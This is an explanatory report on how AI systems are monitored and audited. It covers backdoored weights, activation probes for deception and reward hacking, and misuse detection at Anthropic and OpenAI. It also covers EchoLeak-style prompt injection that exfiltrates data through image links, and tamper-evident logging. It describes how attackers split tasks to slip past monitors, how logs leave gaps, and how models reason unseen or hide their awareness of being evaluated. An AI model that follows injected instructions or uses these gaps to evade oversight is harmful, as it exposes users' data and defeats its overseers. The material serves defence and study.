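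The list should include the weights and the files that usually come with them: a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a chat template that arranges standing instructions and messages into the text the model reads. Someone who edits the template can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights.

Opening a model file can also run code. Many older models use Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can call almost any function. Scanners read the file's instructions without running them and flag suspicious ones, such as a command to start a shell, but an attacker may find a dangerous function that the scanner doesn't flag. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Some models still need separate Python files to run, and operators should review those like any other code.

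File checks would not have exposed Anthropic's faults, because they were in how requests were routed and tokens were chosen. Customers of a hosted service also cannot hash files on the provider's machines.

A backdoor trained into the weights can pass all of these checks. For example, an attacker could add training data that teaches a coding model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular company. The resulting file contains ordinary numbers and no executable code. If the publisher doesn't know about the added data, it will sign the file as usual, just as LiteLLM's official pipeline signed a malicious package in October 2026. Testing the model's answers may also miss the backdoor. If the attacker could have chosen any of 10,000 companies and the test prompts mention 100 of them, the chance of including the right one is 1%.

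An investigator with access to the weights can look for the backdoor inside the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron (a small unit of the model's calculation) in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours. The method needs a clean earlier version, because a backdoor in both models will not appear as a difference.

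### Reading the model's activations

Whoever runs a model can also monitor its internal states, called activations, at each layer of the calculation. A probe is a small program that looks for a particular pattern in them. To build one, researchers collect examples in which the model does something, such as deceive a user, and examples in which it doesn't. They record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*, and find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups:

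*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The result *p* is a score between 0 and 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −2, the activations (1, 1) give *w*·*h* + *b* = −1 and a score of 0.27, while (4, 0) give 4 and a score of 0.98. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, only the second would raise an alert.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed, and they can raise an alert before the model finishes its answer. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, built probes that detect reward hacking in real time. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of this behaviour. Individual neurons can also serve as detectors without labelled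 examples. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally identified harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples.

False alarms accumulate quickly if a probe checks every token. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens and independent errors, about 10% of harmless 1,000-token answers would trigger at least one alert. Averaging the probe's score over many tokens reduces false alarms but may hide a brief signal. A probe also detects only the kinds of activity represented in its training examples.

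*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into sentences. Two copies of a model are trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the original numbers from that description. A better reconstruction implies a more informative description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model recognised that it was being evaluated but did not write this down. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, a plausible sentence could still be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

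Monitoring activations is becoming more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, which weakens monitors that read the chain of thought. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy activation monitors as written reasoning becomes less informative. These monitors can catch problems that others miss, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

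OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewing model, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). If only flagged runs get a fuller review, later layers can't catch problems the probe misses. An operator can measure those misses by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs.

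## Prompts: how Anthropic found an espionage campaign among its users

Even a model that works as intended can serve an attacker, so providers also monitor what their customers ask for. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful break-ins.

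The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The attackers still had to check the results, because some of the passwords Claude claimed to have found did not work.

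### Why single prompts looked harmless

The attackers' software kept track of the overall plan and divided it into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies testing defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and a monitor that checked one exchange at a time would have had no more context than Claude did.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

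Longer records contain signals that a single exchange lacks. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person can type. The amount of data going into Claude also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out. Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person. Other signals appear only when a provider compares several accounts. All of these signals can have innocent explanations.

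| Signal | Records needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several requests per second | One session | An ordinary automated agent |
| Much data in, little text out | One session | A company sorting its own files |
| Tasks that progress from surveying a network to collecting its data | Several sessions | An authorised security test |
| Shared payment card or network address | Several accounts | Colleagues in one office |
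| Nearly identical prompts | Many accounts | A popular template |

Suppose a provider receives these ten requests from three accounts within an hour:

| | Account | Request | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | List Example Chemicals' public websites | Market research |
| 2 | A | Identify the software behind this login page | Web design |
| 3 | B | Look up known faults in this software version | Planning an update |
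| 4 | B | Write a check for one of those faults | Testing the update |
| 5 | C | Explain this server's settings file | Learning a new job |
| 6 | C | Check which of these accounts can still log in | Removing former staff |
| 7 | A | Describe the tables in this database | Writing documentation |
| 8 | B | Find the customer records | Preparing a report |
| 9 | C | Sort these files by how confidential they are | A privacy review |
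| 10 | A | Summarise the work so far for a colleague | The end of a shift |

Suppose also that one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, and that each of these requests is three times as common from attackers as from other customers. If each request counts as independent evidence, *n* requests change the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × 3ⁿ

Account A sent four of the requests, which puts its odds at 81 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.08%. Accounts B and C sent three each and reach only 0.03%. No provider could investigate every account at that level. If the provider notices that all ten requests concern the same company and treats the three accounts as one customer, the odds rise to 59,049 to 100,000, a probability of 37%. If the accounts also share a payment card, and sharing one is ten times as common among attackers, the probability rises to 86%.

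The real figures would be lower, because the requests are not independent. Someone with an innocent reason to send the third request is also likely to send the fourth. An authorised security tester might send all ten, and the attackers of 2025 claimed to be authorised testers. The provider would therefore need evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from Example Chemicals that it had ordered a test.

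### Classifiers, summaries and clusters

The first layer of a provider's monitoring is a set of classifiers, models that sort each prompt or response into categories such as harmful and harmless. They can block a harmful exchange as it happens, but they also flag some harmless exchanges and miss some harmful ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with ratings by Claude on a sample of real conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group that asked for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so these results measure disagreement between two automated systems.

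After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. A stricter classifier can block more legitimate security work, and it still can't detect a plan that an attacker has split across many exchanges.

The next layer summarises a customer's activity over time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A model first condenses each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. For example, thousands of clicks on advertisements suggest fraud, even though one click on a website might be part of a software test.

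The report cites specific exchanges, so a person can check those and a random sample of others before taking action. The model can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, as it did when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives. Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, and 98% complete enough. These figures don't measure how many of the harmful users the system caught, which is harder to determine because nobody knows how many there were.

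The broadest layer looks for groups of similar conversations across many users. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, works in four main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as the task the user requested.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the descriptions into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
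4. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups into broader categories.

Analysts can therefore look for unusual groups without reading the conversations, although a model has read them all. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For general research, Clio discards small groups of conversations and removes private details. Anthropic relaxes these protections in security investigations, where a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Clio found one large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

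Clio is less suitable for finding a single spy. Tamkin and colleagues state that it can't identify rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It could also miss an attacker who spreads a plan over several models. Summaries of each customer's activity seem better suited to cases like the 2025 campaign, although Anthropic has not said which layer detected that campaign.

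Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each. When a study reveals violations of the company's rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team.

Like other reviewing models, Clio is exposed to prompt injection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the research version using artificial medical conversations. If the minimum group size was 50, the attacker added 49 conversations resembling the victim's, so that the victim's conversation completed the group. The attacker also hid instructions for the model to include the victim's illness in the summary. Knowing only the victim's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations.

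Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how practical the attack would be. A later outside audit of the pilot did not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an attacker who adds conversations.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Clustering and comparison between accounts are more useful when an operation is very large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

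That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a regular user. The prompts also looked ordinary. In one typical example, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The pattern became clear when hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

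The copiers tried to hide these links by buying access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Resellers can quickly replace any account that Anthropic bans, so Anthropic tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them.

The numbers grew later in the year, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September.

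| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Alibaba | Not mentioned | Over 151 million from May to July |

The two reports cover different periods, and Anthropic improved its detection between them, so the increase does not show exactly how much copying grew. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence includes network addresses and account details that matched employees' public profiles, but outsiders cannot examine most of it.

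### What outsiders could check

Security researchers made a similar complaint about the espionage report. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file checksums, so that other organisations can search for them in their own logs. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes the lack of these indicators as the main omission from Anthropic's report. A security consultant quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The researcher Kevin Beaumont told the news site CyberScoop that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that outsiders could validate little of the report.

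In its report, Anthropic partly agrees with Beaumont about the techniques. It says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and the novelty was a model running them with little human help. Anthropic also says it shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. That may have helped the victims, but it does not let anyone else check the 80 to 90% figure, which Anthropic inferred from its own records of request speed, volume and activity.

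The September 2026 report is easier to check. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists the attackers' domains, network addresses or malware for several of them. Some findings also have outside support. Microsoft had already described one group's method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and investigators at All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Even so, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims that "cannot be verified".

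Published indicators also go out of date faster than they used to. A Russian espionage group described in the September report had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. A company that searched only for the published files could miss the next version.

The same report describes criminals, activists and other state-linked groups carrying out attacks like the 2025 campaign. One activist targeted 42 organisations and gained access to at least 14. Technical sophistication is therefore no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an attack. Request speed is probably a weaker signal too, because many legitimate customers now run teams of agents.

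### What the provider and its customers can each see

The provider may notice an operation before the victims do, because only the provider sees every customer's account. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to one account and shut it down before the sites had built a real audience.

However, the provider often can't tell what a conversation is for. In 2026 the operators of a group of fake dating apps used Claude to write roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and the payments and the claim that the characters were real people were elsewhere in the apps. The operators also used other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

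When someone steals a business customer's access keys, the customer has better information than the provider. The activist in the September report ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic could see all the requests but couldn't tell which ones the owners had intended to make. An owner could compare its traces with the provider's usage records. If the traces contain 5,000 calls for one day and the provider charged for 8,000, the other 3,000 came from a program the owner wasn't tracing or from a thief.

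Looking for patterns over time requires storing conversations, which conflicts with many companies' privacy rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed systems that let automated monitors search for patterns in records kept on storage the customer controls. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version entered public beta in November 2026. Its warnings go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not need to review the conversations. In OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity.

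These systems let people who know a company's normal work investigate its warnings, but the outcome then depends on whether the company has staff who can tell an attack from an authorised test. To catch an attacker who uses keys stolen from several companies, the provider would still need to compare some information from each company's records.

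## Data flows: the gaps in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Investigators of a suspected leak need to know who opened which documents. This is harder to determine when an AI assistant opens them for an employee. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office software, can read almost anything the signed-in employee can read. In 2025, researchers disclosed two flaws in it. One let employees read a file through Copilot without the file appearing in the audit log, the company's record of who did what. The other let an outsider extract private data by sending an email.

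### From question to answer

Copilot looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt alongside the employee's question before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The model then writes an answer, and the employee's app displays it.

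The app may also load images from addresses in the answer, and an address can carry data out. If the app requests `https://example.net/pic?d=budget-4.2m`, the owner of example.net receives the text after the question mark. Operators therefore need a record at every step:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Every item opened, its author or sender, its sensitivity, and the employee who asked |
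| Prompt assembly | Which passages entered the prompt and where each came from |
| Answer | The text, or a reference to a protected copy of it |
| Display | Every link and image address, and whether the app loaded it |

Copilot's audit record mainly covers retrieval. According to Microsoft, it lists each file, email or other item that Copilot used, with any sensitivity label and a flag for detected prompt injection. It identifies the prompt and the answer by number but doesn't include their text. Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include a field for the links and images in an answer.

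### The file that left no entry

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a product that used Copilot's audit records and noticed that some were incomplete. The log normally named a file when Copilot summarised it, but left the name out when Korman asked for a summary that didn't link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* states that this worked on any file and could also happen by accident.

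Korman reported the flaw the same day. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft later set 17 August for the full fix and let Korman publish from 18 August. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had raised the problem a year earlier, and Pistachio says he had told Microsoft about the same flaw. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, from Bargury's talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, includes a demonstration of "accessing sensitive content without leaving a trace". Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, also reported that attackers could take data through Copilot without producing logs.

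By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". It did not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because it would install the fix itself and customers would not have to do anything. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Microsoft's reasoning suits a flaw whose effects end with the repair, but this one had also left gaps in customers' logs that the fix did not fill.

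Those gaps matter most when a company tries to prove that something did not happen. Suppose an employee left in June 2025, before the fix, to join a competitor, and the log has no entry for a confidential design file. The missing entry could mean either that the employee never opened the file or that Copilot summarised it without linking to it. Hospitals and other organisations that must track access to personal data have the same problem.

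Some of the missing evidence may be in employees' mailboxes. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes how administrators can retrieve Copilot conversations from them. If the company kept these conversations, an investigator could search them for answers that summarise a document missing from the audit log. The article also reports that, after the fix, its author asked Copilot for a summary with no link or reference, and the audit record listed the files. This single test shows that Microsoft closed the known gap, but not that the log is complete.

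Records can also disappear after Copilot creates them. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from the security-training organisation SANS, warns that Copilot's audit activity silently disappears from a company's monitoring if nobody has subscribed to the Audit.General feed. A daily test, like the test ticket for trace queries, could catch both problems by asking Copilot about a file with and without a link.

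### EchoLeak: a leak without a click

Researchers at Aim Labs found the second flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

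The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and add it to the prompt alongside internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put private information into an image address in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

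Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The trace query for the support-ticket attack searches for the same combination. In EchoLeak, however, the data left through Copilot's answer, so a query limited to tool calls would have found nothing.

Several other records would also have looked normal. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because its text was worded like a request to a person, so the detector would not have triggered an alert. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, so the employee could not have noticed it among the answer's sources. A complete retrieval record would have listed the email next to a confidential file, but that is weak evidence of an attack in a company that receives outside email all day.

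The image address would have been much stronger evidence. It contained internal information and a second, outside address, which few legitimate image addresses do. A program could compare each address in an answer with the retrieved documents, or flag unusually long and random-looking strings in case the attacker had encoded the data. An egress baseline of host names, like the one that exposed the tj-actions compromise, would probably have missed the leak, because the app contacted a Microsoft service already on the approved list, and that service contacted the attacker.

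Customers have even less evidence when the assistant makes the request itself from the provider's servers. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's side, so the customer's browser and network records might not show it.

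In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend logging prompts, their sources and egress. They worked from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so they did not test whether these logs would have revealed it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and carries them along as a system uses it. One label records trust: whether an outsider could have written the text. Another records secrecy, for example as the set of people allowed to read it. When a system combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, it applies these rules:

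trust(*x*, *y*) = untrusted if either *x* or *y* is untrusted

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means the people who are in both sets. The labels make it possible to enforce a rule that would have stopped EchoLeak: untrusted input must not steer private data to an outside destination. If *R* is the set of people who would receive the data, the system blocks the action when

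trust = untrusted and *R* contains anyone outside readers

Suppose an employee called Ana asks Copilot about the budget for a new factory, and an attacker has sent Ana an email like the one in EchoLeak. The prompt contains three items:

| Item | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's question | Trusted | Anyone |
| Budget file | Trusted | Ana and Ben |
| Attacker's email | Untrusted | Ana and the attacker |
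| All three combined | Untrusted | Ana |

The answer's text goes only to Ana, so the system displays it. Loading the image would also send information to the owner of example.net, who is not a permitted reader, so the system blocks the image. The block doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the email would not help the attacker.

The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If Ana asks Copilot to send the budget to an outside auditor, and the prompt contains only her request and the file, the system allows the request because no untrusted text influenced the decision. If the prompt also contains a harmless email from a customer, the system blocks the same request.

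Copilot's audit record has only some of the information this rule needs. Its sensitivity label could help determine whether data is secret, but its injection flag can't replace a trust label. The flag shows whether a classifier found something suspicious. A trust label depends on where the text came from, so it would have marked the EchoLeak email as untrusted on arrival.

### What the labels cost

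*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft research system designed to avoid unnecessary blocks. Fides keeps untrusted text out of the main model's prompt by storing the text under a name, such as `email_1`, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the model needs information from the text, a second model without tools can read it. Fides can limit the second model's reply to yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

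The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against that agent or Fides, after the researchers excluded cases the benchmark misjudged. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

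| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovered much of the loss in three of the four groups, but it still completed about half as many banking and messaging tasks as the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids for untrusted text. Some other failures occurred because the model misused the stored names. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised Fides's score on travel tasks to 68%.

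The perfect security result depends on the labels being right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator can't know which fields future attacks will use. They also checked labels before tool calls and treated answers to the user as harmless. An assistant like Copilot would need to check its answers too, since EchoLeak sent data out through an answer.

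CaMeL, another system from 2025, has one model write a plan from the user's request alone, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. CaMeL's software tracks the origin of each value and checks it before every tool call, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In tests with several cooperating agents, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting each agent separately reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because the origin labels disappeared when one agent passed text to another. Carrying the labels between agents stopped all of these attacks.

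Newer models make such benefits harder to measure. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without label checks. AgentDojo's attacks are public and fixed, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply labels to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. Flowsh stores a label with each file, so the label survives into later runs, much like the marks in *AgentLoupe*. It holds back a command's file changes until it has checked them, and asks the user to approve any that break the rules. Compared with a loosely restricted shell that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, Flowsh had these results:

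| Tasks | Change in tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office tasks | 7.9 percentage points fewer | 5.8 times fewer |
| Terminal-Bench (programming and command-line work) | 9.7 percentage points fewer | 22.5 times fewer |

Fewer permission requests may improve security as well as convenience. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and become less attentive as the requests accumulate. In a separate test with no user to ask for permission, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

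Like *AgentLoupe*'s marks, labels can spread until almost everything is both untrusted and secret, a problem called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents and found that the arrangement of agents and tools strongly affected how much useful work the labels blocked. No arrangement eliminated the blocking entirely, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

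More precise tracking could help, since an email in the prompt may not affect the answer. Such tracking is difficult because a model can reword what it reads or act on it much later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) provides 400 test cases for this problem, and the attacker's text influences a later action in half of them. Until tracking this precise is reliable, an operator could record each violation of the rule without blocking it. The operator could then see how much ordinary work the rule would interrupt, and investigators would have a list of risky flows.

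### Making the log trustworthy

Korman's finding suggests that Copilot's log depended partly on which files the answer linked to, although Microsoft has not confirmed the cause. It would be safer for the file store, which grants access, to log each request before releasing a file to Copilot, because then no wording of the prompt could prevent the entry. Pistachio notes that the log records a file opened through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the employee. Korman considers this correct, but it meant that when the Copilot entry was missing, no separate file-access entry revealed the omission.

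*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design of this kind for agents. A service on a separate machine decides whether to allow each tool call and writes the decision to its own log, so an agent that takes over its own machine can't edit the entries.

The log should also be append-only, meaning that its storage accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. A hash chain helps others check this. Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

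*H*ᵢ = *h*(*H*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, ‖ means joining the values, and *h* is a hash function such as SHA-256. This example replaces *h* with simple arithmetic that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry number and the file number, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copilot opened file 204 for Ana | 31 × 0 + 1 + 204 = 205 | 205 |
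| 2 | Copilot opened file 381 for Ana | 31 × 205 + 2 + 381 = 6,738 | 738 |
| 3 | Copilot opened file 112 for Ben | 31 × 738 + 3 + 112 = 22,993 | 993 |

If someone changes file 381 to file 400, the second hash should be 757, which doesn't match the stored 738. Correcting the second hash changes the third from 993 to 582, so the forger has to rewrite every later hash as well. Real logs use cryptographic hashes like those used to check model files.

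An administrator with full control of the log could still recalculate the whole chain. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the entries before it still form a valid chain. Someone else must therefore hold the latest hash and the number of entries, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains. The longer the time between these outside copies, the more recent history a forger could alter unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, suggests making a copy after every privileged action in high-risk systems.

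Permanent logs can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain covers short digests of the stored contents, so the operator can erase the contents after a set period and the chain can still be verified.

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, by leaving out a model reply or inventing a sentence. All 28 records passed the harness's hash-chain check. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

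Records can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. Reading records more carefully is a poor remedy, since one of the better reviewing models in the study noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Dai and colleagues got much better results by comparing the harness's record with a separate log of the traffic between harness and model. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

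*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same comparison to an invented company that claims a person approves every attachment its agent emails to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The extra email might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so an auditor needs another record to tell which. For another email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the company's claim.

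Proving such a claim takes more evidence than disproving it, because an auditor must rule out unrecorded actions. Before 18 August 2025, Copilot's audit log could show that an employee had used Copilot to read a file, but not that nobody had. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

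## Agents: OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A model does most of the reviewing, because no security team could read complete logs of tens of millions of agent runs. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) explains that these agents need close monitoring because they can reach some of the company's internal systems, read the code behind its safeguards and in some cases try to change those safeguards.

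The monitor covers OpenAI's standard internal coding deployments and works in four steps:

1. When a run ends, the reviewing model receives the whole record: all messages, the chain of thought (the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked), the tool calls and their results.
2. The model, which in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules.
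3. Within 30 minutes of the end of the run, it gives any suspicious case a category and a severity level.
4. Staff investigate. Moderate alerts go to two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly and consistently pursues its own goals. Staff see only the runs that the monitor flags, so they read little of their colleagues' ordinary work.

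Alerts can also come from security software on an employee's computer. If the software reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did something unusual, a separate triage agent looks up the run in the Codex logs. The triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approval decisions and any blocked connections, then sends its analysis to the security team (OpenAI, 2026).

### Five months of results

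In its first five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, and it found others that might have gone unnoticed.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. It also means that at most one run in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert. That rate could be low because the monitor judges well or because it misses a lot. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use.

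The employees' reports are weak evidence on this point. Employees and the monitor are both more likely to detect conspicuous behaviour, such as an agent deleting someone's files, and both may miss an agent that conceals its actions well. The monitor's perfect record on reported cases would suggest that it catches nearly everything only if the two detected problems independently. The number of reports also matters. If there were 30 and the monitor caught every case, it could still be missing almost 10% of similar cases.

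Reading unflagged runs at random would not answer the question either. If the monitor missed 10 bad runs in 10 million, someone who read 10,000 unflagged runs would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. Planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor catches is more efficient. OpenAI did this with a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and its latest monitor caught every attempt. But OpenAI says the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

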